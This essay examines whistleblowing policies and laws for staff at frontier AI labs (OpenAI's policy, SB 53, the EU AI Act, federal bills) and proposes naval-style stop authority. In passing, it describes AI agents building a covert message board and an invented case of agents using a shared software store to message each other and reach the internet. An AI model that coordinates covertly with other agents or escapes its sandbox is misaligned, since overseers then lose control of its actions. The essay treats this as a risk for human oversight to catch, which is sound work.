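Most AI labs keep their reporting policies private. AIWI's *AI Companies* rates six developers on openness about their whistleblowing systems. All six acknowledge having a policy, but only OpenAI has published one complete enough for outsiders to assess. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no public policy, so outsiders cannot tell who may use their channels or how soon the companies must respond to a report.

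The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked xAI why it kept its whistleblowing policy private. xAI replied that the policy "only applies to xAI employees". This is a weak reason, because the policy also matters to people deciding whether to work there.

Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that it planned to share more. It has since published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the most serious risks from its models. Employees and board members can use the reporting policy, and outside research partners and evaluators apparently can too. They can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. AIWI notes that this is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Other policies, which Anthropic had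 not published, cover other lawbreaking and misconduct.

OpenAI's policy is therefore the only one that can be compared point by point. The version adopted on 12 January (OpenAI, 2026) treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to OpenAI | The same people |
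| What counts | Breaking the law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policies | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society |
| Who receives it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Colleagues and managers first, as a rule, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Anonymity | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Yes, through the Integrity Line |
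| Deadline for an answer | Acknowledgement within two business days as a goal, and normally an update within 30 days | None |
| Appeal | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Permitted or required | Expected | Encouraged |

OpenAI's Compliance team manages a reporting service called the Integrity Line. OpenAI says it can exchange messages with people who report anonymously but cannot see the data that would identify them.

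OpenAI thus promises an update within a month to an employee who reports a colleague for expense fraud, but sets no deadline for updating one who reports a dangerous model. OpenAI explains that safety concerns take a lot of context to evaluate. That is true, but it could promise an update within 30 days without promising a final judgment by then, as it already does for misconduct.

When an employee escalates a safety concern, Compliance asks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information, but does not try to establish whether the employee is correct. It may conclude that the right people have already considered the matter, or pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. This is a reasonable role, since a compliance team can't be expected to overrule researchers about a model. Whether the right people had enough information would also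 have been worth asking in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff knew that its agents had built a message board but its security leaders did not.

The employee may still get less than the Navy promises a junior sailor. Compliance will tell her when its review is over, but the policy does not guarantee that she will hear the decision-makers' reasons. OpenAI warns that some concerns will not be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction. A Navy captain may also hear an objection and go ahead anyway, but Meier's supervisor had to explain why the junior was right or wrong.

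OpenAI expects staff to report misconduct, such as leaking confidential information or mishandling restricted data. The 2024 version of the policy already included "a responsibility to speak up" about misconduct. The wording is weaker for safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not settled, which the company asks staff to raise. An employee who notices a danger and says nothing therefore seems to break no rule, though telling an outside evaluator too much may well break one. The company places a firmer obligation on managers, who must take concerns seriously and escalate them promptly.

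Employees may also go to an outside authority, such as a regulator, the police or Congress, without telling OpenAI first. METR and newspapers are not such authorities. When OpenAI announced the policy, it said that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. An employee therefore has to know the law to know what she can safely say outside the company.

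### Ratings and missing figures

Two weeks after OpenAI published the revised policy, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version with outside experts and sent its criticisms to OpenAI, which evidently accepted some of them. But the comparison is less meaningful than it seems because the other companies' full policies are private.

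No company in AIWI's ratings publishes figures on how many people use its reporting channels, what happens to their reports, or how many of those people still work there a year later. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI had not committed to publishing such figures. The Integrity Line has been open since April 2024, but outsiders cannot tell how many people have used it.

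Some companies elsewhere publish such numbers. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which released statistics on whistleblowing cases. A company with many reports may have many problems, or its staff may trust the system. AIWI also cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American firms, in which firms with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Edmondson found a similar pattern in hospitals, where better-led wards recorded more errors.

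The limited evidence about AI staff comes from AIWI's own interviews and an anonymous survey. Many insiders didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable asking about it, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using it. People with a grievance are probably more likely to talk to a whistleblowing group, so the interviews can't show how common these fears are. A lab could find out by surveying its own staff.

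### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first American law written for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as a large frontier developer and has extra duties. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, identified only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other companies may have qualified without disclosing how much computing power they used.

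**Which employees the law covers.** For reports about catastrophic risk, the law protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include serious harm from a model and theft of model weights that causes injury or loss. LawAI thinks the definition could cover anyone working on information security, or only a few people on the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The law does not cover contractors, although labs often hire them to test models.

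Other employees still have some protection. California already barred employers from punishing staff who report a violation of the law, and SB 53 added rules that this protection covers. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Frontier developers must also avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Any employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken one of these rules can report it to the authorities.

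The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful federal activity, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and information that is already public. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

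A high threshold keeps minor complaints from flooding the state's hotline, but it also excludes dangers that most people would want reported. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. A cyberattack directed by a person does not qualify, however large it is. The OpenAI staff who worried about the Tumbler Ridge user could not have relied on this part of the law either, because they feared that a person might shoot people.

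An employee must also estimate the damage before anything has happened. She may be quite sure that a safeguard is failing but have no idea whether the result would be a minor embarrassment or a billion-dollar loss. The law requires only "reasonable cause to believe", which helps, but a cautious person may still decide that she can't meet that standard.

The law protects a covered employee's reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. A company may not use a contract or policy to prevent such reports, which would rule out gag clauses like OpenAI's old ones to the extent that they blocked these reports. The law does not explicitly protect going to the press, even in an emergency.

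A large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. It must update the reporter every month on the investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in a report.

SB 53 sets stronger terms than OpenAI's own policy on safety concerns, which has no deadline and lets Compliance decide whether the board hears of a report. If a report meets SB 53's threshold, the law requires monthly updates whatever the policy says. Aschenbrenner sent his security memo to board members himself and received a warning for it, whereas SB 53 requires a large company to take qualifying reports to its directors.

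LawAI found that an employee needs only good faith to submit a report through the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this law if her manager identified and fired her. The law doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify her, which may not be hard on a small team.

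An employee who sues must first show that her report probably contributed to what the company did to her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee because the company holds most of the relevant evidence. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's action would frighten other employees into silence. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

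The state's penalty is at most $10,000 for each violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. Failing to publish a required safety document can cost a large developer up to $1 million. A lawsuit is probably the bigger deterrent, since an employee can seek damages and her lawyers can demand internal messages.

California's attorney general must publish anonymized information about employees' reports every year, beginning on 1 January 2027. That should provide the first official figures on how often AI staff there take their concerns to the state.

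### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends an existing law, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, to cover reports of violations of the Act. Under the Act's timetable, this took effect on 2 August 2026.

The directive covers far more people than SB 53 does. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and volunteers, among others. An organization must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. If it punishes someone who made a report, it must prove that it had other grounds.

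The directive can also protect people who go public, which SB 53 does not do explicitly. They qualify if they reported to the authorities, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. They also qualify if they go straight to the public because they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would expose them to retaliation or let evidence disappear. This comes close to the last request in the Right to Warn letter, but the directive also has the law and the courts decide when the other routes have failed, which the letter did not provide for.

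Its main limit is that a report must concern a breach of EU law. This matters less for AI than it did a few years ago, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep their models secure. An employee can also report a breach that hasn't happened yet, if she reasonably suspects that it is very likely to. But most frontier AI researchers work in the United States, and a European law would probably give them little help if an American employer fired them.

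### The federal proposals

No federal law specifically protects American AI employees who report dangers. Senator Grassley questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements in 2024 and introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". According to the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, the first term covers security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo. The second includes breaches of federal law and failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

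A "substantial and specific danger" standard would let employees report serious risks that no law forbids. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal employees have worked under this standard for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), like the Right to Warn letter, criticizes the usual laws for often protecting only reports of lawbreaking. New York is an exception among the states, and LawAI notes that the state's law covers significant harm to even one person.

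The words "failure to appropriately respond" could weaken the bill. AIWI (2026) wants Congress to delete them because they are undefined and may require employees to prove a second thing. Suppose a researcher tells her manager about a danger the day she discovers it. The company has not yet failed to respond, so her report might not qualify for protection even though the danger is real. A second report a month later would have a better chance, but a law meant to encourage early warnings should protect the first one too.

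The bill's other terms are fairly generous. AIWI notes that it covers former employees and independent contractors, protects reports to supervisors as well as to regulators and Congress, and requires only that people reasonably believe what they report. It would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. Congress almost always passes that bill, so the amendment gave the idea its best chance of a vote, but the Senate failed to take up its version. A motion to limit debate on whether to begin considering it received 50 votes to 46 on 14 July but needed 60 to pass, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House passed its own version eight days later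 by 216 to 212.

In September the watchdog group POGO thought the Senate might negotiate with the House using only its committee's June text. That text was still the Senate's version in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two bills. Senators do not appear to have voted on the whistleblower amendment by early December. Negotiators could still add it, but neither chamber's vote would oblige them to.

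The original bill has made no more progress. The latest action listed in wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is its referral to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A broader House draft, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

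### An engineer who expects a test to go wrong

In an invented case modeled on the Hugging Face break-in, an engineer in California maintains the computers her lab uses to test how well its models can hack. The computers are sealed off, but they all fetch programs from one internal software store. She notices that agents can write to the store as well as read from it. She expects them to leave each other messages there and eventually to use it to reach the internet. Her manager says the tests are due to start on Monday and she can fix the problem afterwards.

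A policy like OpenAI's lists a gap in testing procedures as an example of a valid safety concern. An employee who finds such a gap can report it to Compliance the same day, and the company has promised not to retaliate. But Compliance has no deadline for responding, so the tests may well be over before the employee gets an answer.

SB 53 is less likely to protect her. As an infrastructure engineer, she may not be a "covered employee" at all. If she is, the law covers the kind of danger she foresees, since agents acting alone could carry out a cyberattack, but the danger may not be large enough. The real break-in does not appear to have injured anyone, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. She could argue that agents able to break into one company could also break into a hospital network, and a court might find that reasonable, but she would have to risk her job without knowing how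 it would rule.

Even her conversation with her manager may not be protected, because SB 53 covers internal reports only if they meet the same tests. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, so a manager who was tired of hearing about the software store might be able to fire her without violating SB 53.

She has a better chance if she can show that the company is breaking a rule. Suppose the lab is a large frontier developer and has promised in its published framework to isolate models during dangerous tests. Running the tests on a leaky system might violate SB 53, and any employee may report that. If the lab has promised only "appropriate safeguards", a violation would be much harder to show, so its staff would have less that they could safely report.

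The federal bill would suit her case better. The danger is specific because she can name the exact flaw, and a break-in at other companies would probably count as substantial. She would still have to show that the lab had failed to respond appropriately, but her manager's decision to start the tests anyway is good evidence of that.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it protect her warning? |
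|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Only if she reasonably fears a catastrophe or a violation of the law, and the first route is open only to covered employees |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Linked since 2 August 2026 | Probably, if she worked in Europe and a breach of the Act was very likely |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | In a Senate committee | Probably, once the company had failed to respond |
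| Defense-bill amendment | Introduced in June 2026, with no recorded vote | Probably, on nearly the same terms |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Depends on the final wording |

None of these measures would stop Monday's tests. They could get her compensation or her job back later, and a company that knows this may treat her more carefully. But to keep the agents from getting out, she would need someone with the authority to stop the tests.

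### Sailors and nuclear workers

The standard that Grassley wants for AI staff already applies to military personnel. Under 10 U.S.C. 1034, nobody may punish service members for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or regulation, gross mismanagement, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The law protects reports to Congress, an inspector general or anyone in the chain of command, including reports made as part of a member's normal duties.

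The petty officer who warned the officer of the deck about the shallow water would therefore have a good claim if the officer gave her a bad evaluation for it. She would take her complaint to an inspector general, who would investigate, and a Navy board could then correct her record. She could not sue the officer for damages under this law, but it does protect her first spoken warning to a superior. California's protection for the AI engineer is least certain at that stage.

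42 U.S.C. 5851 protects civilian nuclear workers who tell their employer about a suspected violation of the nuclear safety laws, refuse to take part in one, or give evidence about one. A worker has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can go to federal court if the department has not decided within a year. As in California, an employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The law focuses on violations, but this limits workers much less at a power plant, where detailed federal rules and license conditions govern the equipment. An operator who thinks a pump is unsafe can usually find a requirement that it fails to meet.

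This law does not cover the companies that design and build the Navy's reactors. It applies to many Department of Energy contractors, but excludes any "covered by Executive Order No. 12344", the 1982 order that governs the naval propulsion program. A civilian engineer at one of the program's laboratories therefore can't use it, but separate laws protect employees of federal contractors. A bill to revise some of those rules, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) considered in July, again lists "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" among the things these employees may report.

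The exemption is good evidence that the naval norm does not depend much on nuclear whistleblower law. The norm also predates that law. Rickover was demanding bad news from his staff in the 1950s, but Congress did not pass the nuclear workers' law until 1978 or give service members broad protection from retaliation until 1988, after he had retired. The program relied instead on its training and its reporting lines to the admiral.

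But this does not show that the program's contractors could safely do without the law. Whistleblower laws matter most to someone who no longer trusts the people at the top, and Rickover's system sent bad news up to those people. The exemption also makes it harder to find out what happened to such workers. When a civilian plant fires a worker who complained about safety, the case can leave a public record at the Department of Labor. Naval propulsion contractors produce no such record under this law, so the lack of records is not evidence of how well they treated their critics.

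## Whether an AI lab could adopt the naval norm

The engineer who expected Monday's hacking test to go wrong needed someone with the authority to stop it. No law gives her that authority, but her employer could. A lab could require staff to challenge a dangerous run, require their managers to answer, and let any engineer on duty pause the run until they do.

### The case for adopting it

Junior staff often see trouble first. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) expects the people who work directly with the models in a hypothetical government program to build AGI to notice dangers before its leaders do, and therefore proposes letting even low-level technical staff halt a training run. Pausing a run is technically simple, and most of the delay is in getting permission. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late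 May 2026, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed. The team could have acted at once if it had had the power to pause runs.

The norm also shifts the burden of proof, because on a submarine at "all stop", the officer who wants to go on has to show that it is safe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI labs with NASA before it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA launched anyway, and all seven astronauts died. The seals had eroded on earlier flights without a disaster, so managers had come to accept erosion as normal, and engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

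In all three disasters that Barkett and colleagues examined, people had raised concerns through the proper channels and managers had followed procedure in overruling them, so encouraging staff to speak is not enough. Barkett and colleagues want labs to record safety objections, answer them in writing and send them up a reporting line separate from the managers who are under pressure to release products. They admit they cannot prove AI labs are drifting as NASA did, because companies that were learning from experience might also revise their policies and lose researchers.

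Proposals to borrow from dangerous industries are older than most of the labs' safety policies. Dietterich, in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), argued that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a "high-reliability organization", the term researchers use for places such as aircraft carriers and nuclear plants that run hazardous technology with few accidents. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommended the same practices to AI developers but doubted that they would be enough, because most AI researchers do not understand how to reduce the overall risk. This seriously weakens the analogy, because sailors qualify on a reactor that its designers understand, and nobody yet understands a new AI model well enough to qualify on it in that sense.

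### Nuclear plants, factories and hospitals

Civilian nuclear plants are the closest comparison. In 2004 the industry had a list of eight principles, reproduced by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American plants. One called for a questioning attitude. In 2011 the NRC named nine traits of its own, and its *Safety Culture Policy Statement* asks individuals to "continually challenge existing conditions and activities" in order to find errors. The industry's institute, INPO, published *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* in 2012. What is Nuclear's *Traits of a healthy nuclear safety culture* (2022) lists ten traits, including "Leadership Accountability" and "Environment for Raising Concerns".

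None of these lists includes forceful backup. The nearest trait describes a workplace where, in the NRC's words, staff "feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation". This trait protects people who speak up, but the Navy requires them to do so. The 2004 principle that everyone is personally responsible for nuclear safety comes closer to a duty. More of the superior's side of the norm carried over, since ISHN's *Defining a safety conscious work environment* includes resolving concerns and giving timely feedback to whoever raised them.

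Naming the traits did not guarantee that people would show them. NRC (2011) described security officers who slept in a "ready room" while on shift at a nuclear plant, and attributed most such security weaknesses to causes including poor oversight, complacency and barriers to raising concerns. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture* criticized the commission for praising good safety cultures without requiring plant owners to have one. Under one inspection procedure, NRC inspectors judge whether weak traits contributed to a plant's failings, but they do so after poor performance has already prompted the inspection. Serious accidents at American plants are too rare to show whether the traits made the plants safer.

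For less urgent disagreements, the NRC has a procedure called Differing Professional Opinions. An employee who thinks the agency is wrong, for example about the safety of a plant, can submit the case to a panel of three, who ideally know the subject and work outside the employee's chain of command. A surrogate can argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the procedure as a model because the panel has to resolve the dispute, whereas some other agencies' dissent channels only ensure that leaders hear of it. The paper also notes that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened despite the rules against it.

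The simplest example of stop authority is the Toyota production line, where any worker who suspects a defect may pull a cable to stop the line. Many construction and manufacturing firms also let workers refuse dangerous work, and the Supreme Court held in *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980) that employers may not punish workers who refuse because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. But that right covers only the worker's own labor, and a training run continues when an AI engineer stops working on it.

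There is less evidence about results. Burnham, who recommended the Navy's pillars to the oil and gas industry, gave no figures from companies that had tried them, and conceded that the culture is neither easy nor cheap to create. A 2023 LessWrong post, *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, cites a group of five Iowa hospitals that reported a large fall in serious safety events after about eight years of changing its management and culture. The post expresses uncertainty about whether the figures are believable. If they are right, a lab that started today might not finish until 2034. Hospitals also have an advantage over labs, because everyone can see when a patient dies.

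A lab could easily copy the Navy's rules, but *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating a safety culture as a component that an organization can install. Culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, so a stop button is of little use if pressing it ends careers. Similarly, according to Yang, Rickover thought it impossible to teach management by writing about it, although he kept trying. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside auditors to check whether a lab has a policy and whether its staff actively look for hidden problems.

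### What a challenge is worth

A simple model, with invented numbers, helps to show what each part of the norm does. The organization gains from a challenge when

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the concern is right, q is the chance that speaking up changes the outcome, L is the loss avoided and C is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose an engineer thinks that agents are escaping from a test. There is a 2% chance that she is right, and if she is, a 50% chance that speaking up prevents the harm. An escape would cost the lab $50 million, and pausing the test would cost $100,000. The expected gain from speaking up is 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $500,000, which is five times the cost of the pause. The lab should want her to speak even though she is probably wrong. With these figures, a pause is worth it whenever the chance that she is right exceeds 0.4%, or one in 250.

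The engineer faces different costs. Suppose speaking up gives her a 5% chance of losing her job and $400,000 in unvested equity, an expected equity loss of $20,000. Silence hurts her only if the agents are escaping (a 2% chance) and somebody later finds out that she knew (10%). If she would then lose the same $400,000, her expected loss from silence is $800.

A duty to speak up raises the expected cost of silence. If a review has a 10% chance of finding that she kept quiet about a concern, whether or not the concern was right, and she would then lose a $50,000 bonus, silence costs her another $5,000 on average. A protection instead lowers the expected cost of speaking, to $2,000 if it cuts her chance of dismissal to 0.5%.

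| The lab has | Cost to her of speaking | Cost to her of silence | Cheaper for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $20,000 | $800 | Silence |
| A duty only | $20,000 | $5,800 | Silence |
| A protection only | $2,000 | $800 | Silence |
| Both | $2,000 | $5,800 | Speaking |

With different numbers, either measure alone might be enough. Most people also care about the harm itself, so some engineers would speak up in all four cases.

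Training mainly changes q. If engineers practice stating a concern clearly and managers practice answering one, q might rise from 50% to 80%, which would raise the expected gain to $800,000. Training may also make an engineer more willing to speak, because few people will risk their jobs to tell a manager something he will ignore. Better technical knowledge raises p by helping her rule out false alarms before she calls anyone.

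The model fails when L is enormous. Someone who sets L at human extinction can use it to justify almost any delay for almost any objection, and a colleague who thinks extinction is impossible will reject the calculation. The model works better for specific failures, such as a break-in or a stolen AI model, than for deciding whether to build advanced AI at all.

### Disputed limits

A reactor operator can compare a gauge with a number in a manual, but AI specialists often disagree about which results are dangerous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that AI is opaque, that companies control it and that its safety goals may be ambiguous. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own comparison, because engineers can measure how far a seal has eroded, whereas people often can't tell whether a model's odd behavior is a warning or normal.

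Labs do have some written limits, however. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Its framework had committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and it paused some training, the first time it had done so over safety.

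Limits on how a test runs are also much easier to agree on than limits on a model's capabilities. Two researchers who disagree completely about extinction risk can still agree that agents on sealed computers should not be exchanging messages. Most of the limits an on-call engineer needs are limits on how a test runs.

The objection that a lab can rewrite its limits is harder to answer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. OpenAI had a decent reason, since most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. The LessWrong post describes the same temptation in biology. A former lab worker told its author that scientists did as little safety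 work as they could get away with, and that their leaders argued for the lowest safety category they could justify.

A lab could partly deal with this by forbidding anyone to change a limit while a run is at or near it, and by publishing the old wording beside the new. Outsiders could then check, as Barkett and colleagues suggest, whether the revisions follow new safety findings, which probably means the company is learning, or competitors' launches, which probably means it is lowering its standards.

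### Decisions that take weeks

On a submarine, the people who need to hear an objection are usually in the room. A lab may take weeks to decide on a release, in meetings that most of its staff never attend. An employee with doubts can always put off raising them until the next meeting.

But the Navy doesn't rely on forceful backup for slow decisions either. Its reactor engineers wrote down their dissents, and the admiral considered them before deciding. A lab could likewise use spoken challenges for tests and training runs, and written dissent for releases. It would also need fixed points for hearing that dissent. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests several, including before training starts, before staff begin using a model and before the model gets access to more systems. At each point, the technical team would have to argue that continuing is safe, and a supermajority of a board would have to agree.

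A company would find stopping early harder to accept than a government project would, because its competitors would keep working. Still, a lab can accept a delay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off training its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. The chief executive announced that delay, so it is weak evidence that a junior engineer could have obtained one.

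OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as published in April 2025, lets company leaders approve or reject recommendations from the staff group that oversees this safety framework. A board committee oversees the leaders. A navy captain may also reject advice, but owes the person who gave it a reason.

### Staff who can quit or be fired

A sailor can't resign halfway through a deployment, and a captain can't discharge one overnight. Lab staff can generally leave when they like, and American labs can generally fire them as easily. Many also hold equity that a delayed launch might make less valuable. As a result, labs tend to lose the people most inclined to object. They can also lose people who object to caution, and the LessWrong post warns that researchers who disagree with a pause may take what they know to a less careful company.

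Turnover alone shouldn't stop a lab from adopting the naval norm. Writing in Power Magazine, Meier calls turnover and complacency the two most common reasons that the naval principles stop working, and says the Navy struggles with both. The Navy responds by making everyone new to a ship qualify again. A lab could do the same with new staff before putting them on call.

Dismissal is the harder problem because the company that promises not to retaliate also decides whom to dismiss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic at 90% for its "speak-up culture" based on commitments such as anonymous reporting. That score reveals little about what happens to people who speak up.

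A stronger promise would include a penalty for breaking it. For example, a lab could agree that if it fires someone within a year after they raise a serious safety objection, an outside panel will review the evidence, and the person's equity will keep vesting until the panel decides. A few employees might raise concerns just to delay a deserved dismissal, but the panel could reject those cases quickly. The review would also help a company that had good reasons for a dismissal, because the panel could confirm them without publishing secrets. Without something like this, a lab would be asking its staff to accept a sailor's duty to challenge superiors with much less job security than a sailor has.

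### Too many alarms

If staff challenge everything, their challenges will be worth less. Suppose careless objections lower the chance of being right in the model from 2% to 0.2%. The expected gain then falls to $50,000, half the cost of a pause. Managers who hear ten false alarms a day will also listen less closely to the eleventh, so q falls too. According to the LessWrong post, engineers who have had to sit through pointless testing may start working around the rules.

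The remedy is to match the size of the interruption to the strength of the evidence. The Navy's wording does this by requiring sailors to ask when they have a hunch and to act when they know of an error. A question takes five minutes and a pause may take hours, so a lab can welcome questions based on very little evidence and reserve pauses for a broken limit or an anomaly that nobody can explain. It should count false alarms by type, never by person, so that it can fix bad instruments.

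Labs already spend a lot on automated monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. An occasional pause called by a person would probably cost little by comparison.

### Open dissent in an emergency

A team fighting a fire can't follow two leaders. The naval officer Jimmy Drennan learned this during a drill on the cruiser USS Anzio, while leading a team putting on firefighting gear. The damage control assistant, directing the drill from another compartment, announced that every team but Drennan's had reported finishing. His sailors began skipping steps to catch up, so he shouted that he didn't care what the assistant said and wanted them to do it right. The chief engineer grabbed his arm and told him never to do that again.

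Drennan writes in *Lessons on Dissent from a Navy Ship* that he now thinks the engineer was right. His sailors had to choose between two officers, and in a later emergency they might have waited to hear whether he agreed with an order before obeying it. Most of them followed the assistant anyway, because Drennan had been aboard for only a few weeks. He advises officers to earn a reputation for competence before they dissent, to dissent in private, and usually to state their objection only once.

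Drennan's advice that "once is enough" seems to contradict forceful backup, which requires a second attempt. It suits a dispute about policy, where the superior has heard the argument and nothing is about to go wrong, but it would have been poor advice for the quartermaster on USS Connecticut. In his own case, Drennan had not challenged the assistant even once, and had instead told other people to ignore the assistant. Under the norm, he would have told his sailors to complete every step, which was his job, and told the assistant that the team needed three more minutes, so nobody would have had to choose whom to obey.

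Drennan also describes a meeting in a four-star general's office, where he was the most junior person. Nobody had offered a serious alternative to continuing an operation, so he recommended that they consider ending it. The general listened, but Drennan can't say whether he took the advice. Several officers told Drennan afterward that they agreed, so the general had nearly finished the meeting without hearing a doubt that some of his staff shared.

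This suggests that a lab should have one person direct the response to an incident, and that staff should send every challenge to that person. A call to pause a test is a reasonable exception, because it gives everyone the same instruction. But staff should not have the right to pause the response itself, because an engineer might then interrupt the security team while it was shutting out an attacker.

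### An on-call engineer at 2:10 a.m.

In another invented case, a lab is testing 400 agents overnight on separate, sealed computers. Under its written limit, no agent may read anything another agent has written. If one seems to have done so, the staff on call must pause the run within 30 minutes unless they can show that it was a false alarm. OpenAI has a similar 30-minute rule for its most severe automatic alerts, but this lab's rule also applies when a person notices the problem.

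At 2:10 the on-call engineer sees that one agent has opened another agent's file. She calls the researcher who owns the test, with the security lead on the line, and says, "Agent 212 opened a file that agent 87 wrote. Our limit is no shared files. I recommend pausing now."

He says the file is probably left over from yesterday and that he needs the results by nine. She checks and finds that agent 87 wrote it at 2:04, hours after the run began. She tells him this and says she will pause the run at 2:40 unless he can show her how the file got there. He can't, so at 2:40 she pauses it.

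| Question | The lab's rule |
|---|---|
| Who may pause the run? | Anyone on call, without permission, for up to four hours |
| Who must answer her? | The security lead within an hour of the pause, and the head of research before the four hours are up if the matter is still open |
| What if nobody answers? | The run stays paused |
| Who may restart it? | The security lead and the test's owner together, once they can explain the file |
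| What do they record? | The log entries, her words, each reply with its time, and the reason for restarting |

At 3:25 the security lead finds that a backup program copied the file to the wrong computer. The program had connected machines that were supposed to be isolated from each other, and the agents had not been cooperating. The team switches the program off and restarts the run at 4:10, and the results arrive at 10:30. By noon the security lead has warned every other team that uses the same program. OpenAI's staff missed that last step in May 2026, when one team's observations did not reach the people who needed them.

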